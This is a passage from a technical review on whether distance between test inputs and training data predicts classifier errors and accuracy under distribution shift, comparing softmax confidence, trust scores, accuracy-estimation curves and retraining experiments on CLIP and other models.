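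Some earlier comparisons probably understated how well the model's own confidence finds errors. Computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and at that precision the transformer's top probability rounded to exactly 1 for 82% of CIFAR-10 images, so the score couldn't rank those images against each other. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC for finding errors rose from 0.86 to 0.95. Jaeger and colleagues used 64 bits throughout.

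Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical image datasets, including breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, and similarly found that no score consistently beat softmax. They trained each network five times and, where they could, kept its settings the same for every score, so that a score would not look better just because its network made fewer mistakes. The result held when they repeated most of the comparison with two other types of network. However, with a cut-off that rejected 20% of the correct answers, softmax still let through a large share of the errors on most datasets.

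Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, checked whether nearest-neighbour distance in learned features (the latent space) tracks accuracy, but did not test softmax. They trained networks to recognise ten types of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. They set the distance threshold to flag about 1% of such images, then applied four of the networks to other images. The table gives the ranges across these four networks.

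| Test images | Flagged as foreign | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, but the networks were more accurate on the clean images. The clean images differ from the noisy training images but are not harder to classify. On the steeper images, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, although this set had only 114 images.

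Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting foreign inputs in the latent space cannot replace measuring performance. Their results support this for comparisons between different kinds of image. Among the real images, however, distance was somewhat predictive of errors. All four networks were less accurate on the flagged images. For one network, accuracy was 52% on flagged images and 76% on the rest, and the 30% of images that were flagged contained 47% of its errors.

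### The trust score

A distance score can also use the training labels. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score, which works with any classifier and any representation:

1. For each class, drop the training examples in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers or wrongly labelled.
2. Measure the distance from the test input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
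3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first.

A score well above 1 means that the input is much closer to the predicted class than to any other class, while a score below 1 means that another class is closer.

Suppose a network labels three images "dog":

| Image | Distance to nearest dog | Distance to nearest other class | Trust score |
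|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf mistaken for a dog | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grey animal in snow | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | 6 | 18 | 3 |

The plain nearest-neighbour distance is 1 for the first two images and 6 for the sketch, so it ranks the sketch as by far the riskiest, while the trust score ranks it as the safest. The trust score is also unaffected by scale because it divides one distance by the other. If a change in the images doubles every distance, the plain distance doubles but the trust score stays the same.

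Jiang and colleagues proved that, when the classes are reasonably well separated, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably doesn't. This guarantee is weaker than one about errors, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) relies on the same guarantee to estimate how far down a classifier's list of answers the correct one is likely to be.

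Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small public datasets with three types of classifier. It identified right and wrong answers more precisely than the classifier's own confidence, but the advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, where they computed distances in the networks' learned features, the trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence. They describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative.

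Bernhardt and colleagues also tested the trust score, which did well on some of the medical datasets but significantly worse than softmax on two, the kidney cells and the chest X-rays. The classes in these two datasets were less clearly separated in the learned features.

The ratio probably adds little when it is computed from a network's own features, because the network has already arranged those features by class. The predicted class is then usually the nearest one, and the ratio is close to 1 mostly for inputs near a decision boundary, where the softmax probability is low too. A cat image that the network places among the dogs gets both a high trust score and a high softmax probability. For a small table of measurements, the ratio can use the raw inputs, so it is more likely to contradict the classifier.

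### When confidence stays high far from the data

Softmax confidence fails most clearly on inputs unlike anything in the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of training methods meant to make confidence more reliable, notes that softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrarily high.

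Suppose, for example, that a classifier has one feature x, with the training dogs at x = 1 and the training cats at x = −1, and the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 2x. The softmax probability of "dog" is 88% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5, where there are no training examples. Between these points, the distance to the nearest training example grows from 0 to 4. At x = 5 the trust score is 6/4 = 1.5, and it falls towards 1 as x increases further. Both distance-based scores indicate a less reliable prediction as the input moves away from the data, while the classifier's confidence rises.

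Softmax confidence can be high on foreign inputs and still be useful for detecting them, as long as it is higher on ordinary inputs. The digit classifier was more confident on real digits than on noise, and the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.90. But when Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and then gave it blog posts, its average confidence on the posts was 93%, and the AUROC for separating blog words from newspaper words was only 0.61.

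### Combining distance with confidence

Distance and confidence fail on different inputs, so it makes sense to combine them. *VOLTA* describes two methods that do this. SIRC adjusts the softmax score with information from the features, and matched or beat softmax alone at separating out-of-distribution inputs from correctly classified ones. Density-Softmax multiplies a density estimate into the softmax layer, so the predicted probabilities become more uniform as the input moves away from the training data.

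Adding distance can make the score worse at finding errors on ordinary images. Gogulapati combined the signals with logistic regression on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score found the 708 errors among 10,000 test images.

| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| Softmax and entropy | 0.924 |
| Softmax, entropy and distance | 0.881 |
| Distance to the centre of the predicted class | 0.822 |

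An ideal combination would have ignored distance if it added nothing. Gogulapati points out that logistic regression fits the probability of an error, not the ranking, which may explain why the combination did worse. The regression also had only 76 errors to learn from.

The lower AUROC mattered in practice. Gogulapati looked for cut-offs that would keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with 95% confidence across all the cut-offs considered. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the cut-off, a cut-off on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and one on the three-signal combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no cut-off on distance or on the three-signal combination met the target. At that size, even a cut-off with no errors among its accepted images qualifies only if it accepts at least 171 of the 250, so a few errors among the images a score ranks as most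 reliable are enough to rule that score out. The experiment covers one network and one dataset, with no distribution shift.

Shin and Kim explain why most feature distances add so little to softmax. In their tests, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax. The gain shrank because most of what the class labels add to distance is already in the softmax probability.

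Softmax does leave something out. It reduces an image's 768 features to one number, so a small change in the features along any of 767 directions leaves that number almost unchanged. Shin and Kim's method measures distance only in directions that matter little for separating the classes, and then combines it with softmax:

combined score = w × ln(confidence rank) + (1 − w) × ln(distance rank)

The confidence rank is the share of correctly classified validation images that are no more confident than the test image. The distance rank is the share of those images that lie at least as far from the training data as the test image does. Ordinary validation images are used to set the weight w. Suppose w is 0.8 and two test images both have a confidence rank of 0.5. If their distance ranks are 0.5 and 0.01, their combined scores are −0.69 and −1.48, so the second image is rejected first, although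 softmax confidence alone would rank them equally.

Across five networks and many shifted versions of ImageNet, combining distance with softmax confidence matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The gains were larger on natural shifts, such as artistic renditions of objects, than on artificial corruptions, and larger where softmax alone ranked errors poorly. Of two versions of the same vision transformer, the one with weaker softmax performance gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. A user can therefore measure softmax's AUROC on ordinary validation images first, and expect little from adding distance if that AUROC is already high.

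*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that in careful evaluations, elaborate scores rarely find errors better than softmax confidence and closely related scores do. It also cites a benchmark of medical image classifiers under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

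## Predicting accuracy on a whole test set

A hospital that buys a new scanner may only need to know whether a model is accurate enough to use on the new scans, not which of its diagnoses are wrong. Labelling enough scans to measure this can be slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from the distance between the new scans and the training data, which they can compute without labelling the new scans.

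### From distances to an expected accuracy

1. Collect labelled inputs that the model didn't train on, some close to the training data and some far from it.
2. Group them by distance and measure the accuracy in each group, or fit a curve through the groups.
3. Measure the distances in the unlabelled test set and find the share of inputs in each group.
4. Multiply each group's accuracy by its share and add up the results.

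Suppose the animal classifier gets 95% of near images right, 85% of those at a middle distance and 60% of far ones.

| Test set | Near | Middle | Far | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly familiar images | 50% | 30% | 20% | 85% |
| Mostly unfamiliar images | 20% | 30% | 50% | 74.5% |

The estimate depends on how precisely each group's accuracy was measured on the labelled data. If the 60% comes from only 50 labelled images, its standard error is about 7 percentage points. This adds 1.4 points of uncertainty to the first estimate and 3.5 to the second. The procedure also assumes that images at a given distance are as hard to classify in the new set as in the labelled one.

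In *DJEnsemble*, Souto, Pereira and colleagues (2020) used such curves to choose between weather-forecasting models trained on different regions. For each model, they took data from regions unlike its training region, added more and more random noise, and recorded the distance from the training data and the forecast error at each step. They fitted a polynomial to these pairs, then assigned each part of a new map to a model that had a low predicted error and took little compute to run.

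Ecologists can do without the curve by choosing labelled data whose distances match those of the new data. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend dividing the training sites into cross-validation folds so that held-out sites are about as far from the remaining sites as map locations are from the full training set. The choice of held-out data can greatly change the accuracy estimate. In a study they cite of forest biomass in central Africa, the model appeared to explain between 14% and 53% of the variation, depending on the evaluation method.

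In simulations of forest biomass in the Amazon, matched folds gave reliable error estimates when the sites were scattered at random, missed some areas or formed clusters. When the model had to predict for a new region, the estimates were too optimistic. They came closer to the true error when the researchers counted only predictions inside the area of applicability.

### Binding of immune receptors

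Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) fitted curves of this kind for ten models that predict whether an immune receptor binds a target, such as a fragment of a virus. Five models cover T-cell receptors and five cover B-cell receptors. Each failed laboratory test of a predicted pair wastes time and materials, so it helps to know in advance how well a model will do on a new set of targets.

The CaliPPer method compares amino-acid sequences. A T-cell example has three sequences, one for the target fragment and two for parts of the receptor. CaliPPer computes a standardised distance for each sequence and keeps the largest after weighting, so a pair counts as distant if any heavily weighted part is unfamiliar. It then averages over the 50 nearest training examples, or 30 for B-cell receptors. Sequences that recur often in the training set get more weight, which for T cells means the target fragments.

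In the T-cell models, the average correlation between distance and performance was 0.87 in absolute value when the distance combined the sequences, compared with 0.43 when it used only one receptor sequence. Zheng and colleagues also cite a benchmark of 50 T-cell models that found practically no correlation (below 0.1) between performance and the average number of sequence edits separating test from training examples.

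They measured performance partly by AUROC, which here is the probability that a model scores a random binding pair above a random non-binding one. Performance fell with distance in all ten models, approximately exponentially. The basic curve is:

performance at distance d = a × e^(−b × d) + c + β × p

Here p is the model's average predicted probability of binding for the group, which corrects for differences between datasets, and a, b, c and β are constants fitted to labelled data. If a is 0.35, b is 0.5, c is 0.55 and β is 0, performance is 0.90 at a distance of 0, 0.76 at 1 and 0.63 at 3, and it levels off at 0.55.

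The full CaliPPer method combines distance with an existing technique, PAPE, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new data and uses them to calibrate the model's probabilities. It applies PAPE first, then fits a distance curve to the remaining errors.

| Receptors and test data | Labelled data used for the curve | Average error of the prediction | Correlation of predicted and actual performance |
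|---|---|---|---|
| T-cell, cross-validation | Other folds | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| B-cell, cross-validation | Other folds | 0.017 | 0.964 |
| T-cell, separate test sets | Other test sets | 0.036 | 0.956 |
| B-cell, separate test sets | One held-out fold | 0.070 | 0.407 |

The near-perfect results come from cross-validation, where performance varied between folds with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02, so assuming that a new fold would resemble the others would also have given close predictions. The correlations pool several models and performance measures, which tends to raise them.

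The B-cell models had the largest error, 0.070, on three separate test sets, two of coronavirus variants and one of influenza. The T-cell models' curves could use labelled data from five other test sets, while the B-cell curves used one fold from the same pool as the training data, which may explain part of the difference in error.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the narrow range of actual performance across the B-cell test sets, where AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.20 for T cells. But if the B-cell AUROCs follow a bell curve, always guessing their average would give an error of about 0.07, roughly the same as CaliPPer's 0.070. The comparison is rough, because CaliPPer's figure also covers a second performance measure and a user wouldn't know the average in advance. Still, it suggests that CaliPPer did little to separate easy B-cell test sets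 from hard ones.

Distance alone also predicted performance less well than the headline figures suggest. On the separate T-cell test sets, a curve using only distance gave a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual AUROC. Adding the average predicted probability raised the correlation to 0.75. But PAPE without distance missed much of the variation. When examples were grouped by distance, its predicted AUROCs spanned a range of 0.13, while the actual ones spanned 0.37. On five published studies, adding distance lowered the average AUROC error only from 0.033 to 0.031.

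### One distance for a whole dataset

Instead of measuring each input, one can compute a single distance between two datasets. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and the spread of the learned features:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the two datasets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and 3 and 2 in the test data, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

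Fitting accuracy against this distance takes many labelled datasets, because each one supplies a single point. Deng and Zheng made their own by replacing the backgrounds of labelled images and then rotating or shifting the images or changing their colours, which left the correct labels unchanged. This gave them 3,000 versions of a set of handwritten digits and 1,600 of a set of photographs. Across these synthetic datasets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91.

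They then predicted accuracy on five real datasets, using either a straight line fitted to the Fréchet distance or a small neural network that also received the feature averages and a summary of the covariances.

| Real test set | True accuracy | Predicted from distance alone | Predicted from distance, averages and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
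| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

Caltech lies far from the training photographs but is easy to classify, because its images show prominent objects on simple backgrounds. A linear model in which accuracy falls with distance must predict a low accuracy for it. The neural network can learn from the synthetic datasets that some kinds of distant images are easy to classify.

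A strong correlation on synthetic data therefore did not guarantee good estimates on real data, and only five real datasets were tested. On the photographs, confidence alone did better than the neural network. Estimating accuracy as the share of images with a top probability above 0.7 gave a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the neural network. On the digits, the same rule had an error of 18.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the neural network.

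### Correcting confidence with distance

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) presents a method that needs no labelled or synthetic examples of the shift. It starts from average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a confidence cut-off on ordinary validation images so that the share below it equals the model's error rate on those images. ATC then estimates accuracy on new images as the share above the cut-off. Its estimate tends to be too high under natural shifts, because confidence can stay high far from the training data.

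Roschewitz and Glocker count an image as correct only if it passes a confidence check and is close to the training data. An image is too far away if its average distance to the 25 nearest training images, measured in the last hidden layer, exceeds the 99th percentile for validation images. They set a separate cut-off for each class where there are enough images. If 850 of 1,000 new images pass the confidence check but 120 of these are too far away, the estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 73%.

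The tests covered 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 models each. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the shifts. COT is a rival method that compares the model's predicted probabilities with the class frequencies in the original data.

| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs to a new, similar set | 1.9 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
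| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 | 12.6 |

The method's median reduction in error was 30% relative to ATC and 27% relative to COT, and it matched or beat the best alternative on 10 of the 13 tasks. When ATC also used separate confidence cut-offs for each class, the median reduction relative to it was 13%. Nearest-neighbour distance worked better than Mahalanobis distance overall.

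The check made the estimate worse for wildlife camera images. Roschewitz and Glocker explain that the validation images lacked some of the animals, which led to poor distance cut-offs. They warn that the check can also make the estimate far too low on heavy shifts, such as from photographs to paintings, because it treats every distant image as wrong. If the animal classifier's far group fell beyond the cut-off, the group's accuracy would be counted as 0% instead of 60%, and the expected accuracy on the mostly unfamiliar images would drop from 74.5% to 44.5%.

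On that shift, COT had less than half the error of the distance check. CaliPPer fits performance at each distance instead of assuming zero accuracy, but it needs labelled examples far from the training data.

### Accurate for groups, weak for individuals

Distance can predict the average accuracy of groups almost perfectly but be much worse at predicting whether the model will misclassify a single input. If the three groups in the worked example have distances of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between distance and accuracy is −0.97. But in the mostly familiar test set, the AUROC of distance for finding errors is only 0.75. Of every 100 images, the model misclassifies 15: 2.5 near, 4.5 in the middle and 8 far. Rejecting the 20 far images removes just over half of the errors, but also rejects 12 images that the model classified correctly.

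The variance shows how much the averages hide. Whether an image is classified correctly has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The variance between the three groups is:

0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0175

The distance group therefore accounts for only 14% of the variation between images. The other 86% is variation within groups, and averaging over many images nearly removes it. With 1,000 images in a group, chance shifts the group's accuracy by only about one percentage point, while accuracy differs between groups by 10 to 35 points.

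CaliPPer's results show a similar gap. Across groups, the correlation between distance and average precision was 0.80 to 0.92 in absolute value. Zheng and colleagues also used distance to adjust each receptor pair's score, which can change how the pairs rank, but this shifted each model's average AUROC by only −0.001 to +0.069. Gains were larger on some unfamiliar targets, up to 0.20.

In genetics, a polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height, by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. Researchers estimate these effects from a large sample of people, and the score is less accurate for people whose genomes differ more from that sample. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, found a correlation of −0.95 between genetic distance from the sample and accuracy averaged over 84 traits. Even among people of European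 ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the farthest tenth than in the closest tenth.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, describe accuracy for individuals in the UK Biobank, a large health database, as "extremely noisy" and not well predicted by genetic distance. Socioeconomic measures explained the variation in accuracy about as well as genetic distance did.

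These findings are compatible, because a polygenic score leaves out most of what determines many traits. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports that scores built from people of European ancestry explained between 0.32% and 11% of the variation in five traits, even in other people of European ancestry. The omitted factors affect a person's error at any genetic distance. Still, averaged over the traits, the scores kept 22.5% of their accuracy in people of East Asian ancestry and only 3.8% in people of African ancestry.

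The relation across groups isn't always so regular. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy for several immune-related traits dropped to nearly zero at intermediate distances. For type 2 diabetes, the score's precision stayed about constant with distance, and its recall went up. A curve fitted to one trait or one measure of accuracy may therefore be wrong for another.

### When the fitted curve breaks

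A curve fitted to one kind of shift may not hold for another. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) builds on Deng and Zheng's approach with a richer description of each dataset. The newer method's error was as low as 1.28 percentage points on artificially corrupted images but always above 7 on a collection of real ones. Souto and colleagues' weather curves carry a similar risk, because they were fitted to data with added noise and a new region may differ in other ways. Deng and Zheng point out that their method would still produce an accuracy estimate, though a clearly wrong one, for a dataset with entirely different classes.

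A change in label frequencies can also make the procedure's estimate wrong, even when the distances stay the same. Suppose the classifier gets 80% of far dogs and 40% of far wolves right. If the labelled far images are half dogs and half wolves, its accuracy on them is 60%. If 90% of the far images in the new set are wolves, its accuracy on those is 44%. Roschewitz and Glocker expect COT to have trouble here too, because it assumes that the classes are as common in the new data as in the old. CaliPPer includes a term for the average predicted probability, which corrects for some of this, but only as far as the model's predictions reflect the change.

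When unlabelled examples are farther from the training data than any labelled example, their estimated performance depends on the shape chosen for the curve. In the exponential example, performance is 0.76 at a distance of 1 and 0.63 at 3. At a distance of 6, the exponential gives 0.57, while a straight line through the same two points gives 0.43. If the labelled data stop at 3, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth. Zheng and colleagues warn that their predictions become less reliable in such cases, and they recommend comparing the range of distances in the labelled and unlabelled data before using the curve. They also ask for at least 30 labelled examples in each distance group, with at least 8 from the rarer class.

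Labelling a small random sample of the new data avoids all three problems. Linnenbrink and colleagues likewise say that only a random sample of the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy. If a classifier's true accuracy is 75%, labelling 100 random inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. That is smaller than the average error of the distance-corrected estimates on several of Roschewitz and Glocker's shifts.

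## Removing similar training examples and retraining

Collecting more training examples near the inputs a model gets wrong will help only if the model gets them wrong because they are far from the training data. A curve that predicts accuracy from distance doesn't show whether distance is the cause.

Suppose an animal classifier gets 90% of clear photographs right and 50% of blurred ones, whatever their distance from the training data. Clear photographs are more common, so they tend to have similar training examples. If 80% of the near photographs are clear and only 30% of the far ones are, accuracy is 82% on the near group and 62% on the far group. Distance predicts accuracy well here, but adding training examples close to the far photographs would not change accuracy on them.

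The direct test is to delete the training examples nearest to the test inputs and retrain, then compare with a control model retrained after the same number of random deletions. The test inputs stay the same, so their difficulty can't explain a drop in accuracy.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. Language models did worse on trivia questions with few relevant documents in their training text, but such questions might also be harder for other reasons. To test this, the researchers deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and retrained a model. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on those that had few, which the original model already answered badly. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that deleting documents relevant to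 a fact consistently makes a model less likely to learn it, but the model sometimes learns it anyway.

Retraining does not isolate the effect of similar training examples if the test inputs also differ between conditions. In *When unlearning is free* (2025), researchers deleted 40 food photographs that still had a similar photograph in the training set, retrained the model and tested it on the deleted ones. Accuracy was higher when the remaining photograph was more similar, but the researchers used different test photographs at each level of similarity, and those with closer matches may have been easier.

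### Deleting the images nearest to the test set

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it can classify an image by choosing the best-fitting caption, such as "a photo of a dog". It does far better on sketches than classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, and one possible reason is that its training images from the web include sketches very similar to the test sketches.

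The test set was ImageNet-Sketch, about 50,000 sketches of the objects in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Only 0.04% of the sketches had near-duplicates in the ImageNet training set.

Similarity here is the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between two images' features in a trained CLIP encoder. Accuracy rose steadily with the similarity of the nearest training image, from 35% for sketches without a close match (a similarity of 0.38) up to 69% for sketches with a duplicate in the training data.

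To test whether the similar images caused the higher accuracy, they first removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left 199 million images (LAION-200M). They then deleted 50, 100 or 150 million of these, starting with the images most similar to the test set, starting with the least similar, or at random. They trained a new CLIP model on each remaining set, which took several days per model.

Deleting the most similar training images reduced accuracy on the sketches much faster than deleting images at random. Deleting the least similar images did little harm. A model trained without the 100 million images least similar to the sketches had an accuracy of 50.2%, compared with 48.6% for the model trained on all of LAION-200M. The pattern was the same for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

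Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked whether the similar images were simply the best in the collection, useful for any task, by testing the models on handwritten digits and house numbers. Deleting the images most similar to the ImageNet test sets raised accuracy on these tasks in several cases, and deleting the least similar ones lowered it. The similar images therefore helped with ImageNet's subjects in particular.

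This experiment shows that relevant training data matter, but not that the closest neighbours do, because deleting 50 million images to move the training set away from 50,000 sketches also removes many images that are only loosely related to any of the sketches.

### Matching ImageNet's distance to the sketches

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then deleted only as many images as it took to make LAION-200M no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is:

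1. Add the ImageNet training images to LAION-200M.
2. For each test sketch, find the similarity of the closest ImageNet training image.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
4. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is removed. Each sketch is then as far from its nearest image in the pruned collection as it is from its nearest image in ImageNet.

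The procedure deleted 8.3 million images, about 4% of the collection, and retraining on the rest lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.21% to 44.78%. The retrained model got 68.34% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. Among models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on sketches fairly regularly, and a model with this photograph accuracy should get only about 14% of the sketches right. The original CLIP model beat that figure by about 36 percentage points, and deleting the most similar images removed 5.4 points, or 15%, of that lead.

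The results on other test sets were similar. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects. Deleting 5.7 million training images to match its distances lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. On four test sets of photographs, matching the distances required deleting at most 380,000 images and changed accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The 14% comparison reflects more than distance, because CLIP also learns from captions and ImageNet classifiers don't. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP's training images matter more than its captions, but LAION and ImageNet also differ in how many of their images are fairly similar to the sketches. Although their nearest-neighbour distances matched after pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a sketch was at least 90% of the cut-off, while ImageNet had 131,000. Mayilvahanan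 and colleagues expect this large supply of fairly similar images to explain much of CLIP's accuracy.

### Removing a whole visual style

The pruned collection also still contained millions of drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They trained and tested the classifiers on thousands of hand-labelled images and set them so that 98% of the labels they assigned were correct. By this measure, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M and at least 6.4% of the 2023 study's most heavily pruned collection, which was no closer than ImageNet to any of six test sets. About three quarters of the clearly recognisable renditions remained after the pruning.

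The 2024 study then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifiers confidently identified as photographs. The table compares this model with two others trained on the same number of images. The researchers also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as photographs among the sketches.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
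| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high. The gap was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The second row is the cleaner comparison because it changes only the 13 million replaced images, while the random sample also contains many posters, collages and other images that are neither clearly photographs nor clearly renditions.

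The two studies' measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 study. For a test sketch of a dog, the 2023 procedure deleted closely similar sketches of dogs but left many sketches of cats, cars and chairs. A model may learn from these how line drawings represent objects, and it can learn what dogs look like from photographs. The 2023 paper raised this possibility. Removing every rendition takes away those other sketches too. The 2024 study also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, which fits this explanation.

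The second study does undermine the claim that CLIP's large and varied training set lets it generalise to styles it hasn't seen. CLIP doesn't need close copies of a test sketch in its training set, but it needs other drawings, and nearest-neighbour distance can't measure their contribution.

### Test sets that overlap with the training data

Near-duplicates are the extreme case of a small distance between test and training examples. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for them in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a network's learned features to find the nearest training image to each test image. One person then inspected the pairs in order of distance, because a cut-off on distance alone would have counted too many different images as duplicates.

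Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, nearly all of them in the training set. Most showed the same original picture with a change such as a colour shift or a different crop. ResNet-110 misclassified 5.3% of the full CIFAR-10 test set but none of the test images with training duplicates. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding error rates were 26.1% and 2.9%.

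Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source as the CIFAR datasets. Across six networks, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so the duplicates had lowered every network's error by a similar amount.

Barz and Denzler changed the test images and left the training set alone, so their experiment does not test whether similar training images cause lower error. The new images may also be harder than average. The rise in ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 implies that it got about 35% of the replacements wrong, compared with about 29% of the images that stayed.

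Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, changed the training set for models that predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Nearly half of the protein–molecule pairs in a standard benchmark closely resembled a pair in the usual training data. Averaging the binding strengths of the five most similar training pairs gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.72 with the true values, which is competitive with some published neural networks.

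Graber and colleagues deleted the 4% of training pairs that resembled a benchmark pair, and another 7.8% that were redundant with other training pairs. The simple program's correlation fell to 0.65. They also retrained two published networks. Pafnucy lost much of its accuracy and fell close to the simple program's level, while GenScore lost much less. Their own network, GEMS, kept its high accuracy.

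However, their filter is biased because it deleted a similar training pair only if its binding strength was also close to the benchmark pair's. Similar pairs with a different binding strength stayed in, and these would often mislead a model that relies on close neighbours. This makes the remaining training set harder to learn from than one pruned by distance alone.

### The most similar examples and the most influential ones

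*Datamodels* (2022) describes deletions chosen separately for each test image, whereas the experiments so far concern whole test sets. The researchers trained a very large number of networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts how strongly a network favours the correct class, based on which images were in its training subset. They then used the formula to choose which images to delete, and retrained to check the effect.

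Among 300 random test images, about half were misclassified after 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images were deleted, and a fifth after fewer than 40 were deleted. When deletions were chosen by simpler measures, including distance in a pretrained network's features, even the best measure required deleting more than 600 images to change the answer for a fifth of the test images. The most influential training images did look like the test image, so similarity matters, but feature distance does a poor job of identifying which of the similar images matter most.

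Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a comparable result in small language models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. For 15 grammatical patterns, they estimated how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. They excluded sentences that contained the pattern itself, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the text) and retrained.

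Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than deleting random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. It also lowered accuracy more than deleting the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test material. The influential sentences shared few more words with the tests than random sentences did, but they matched part of the pattern's grammatical structure much more often. A distance based on grammatical structure might therefore predict errors better than one based on words.

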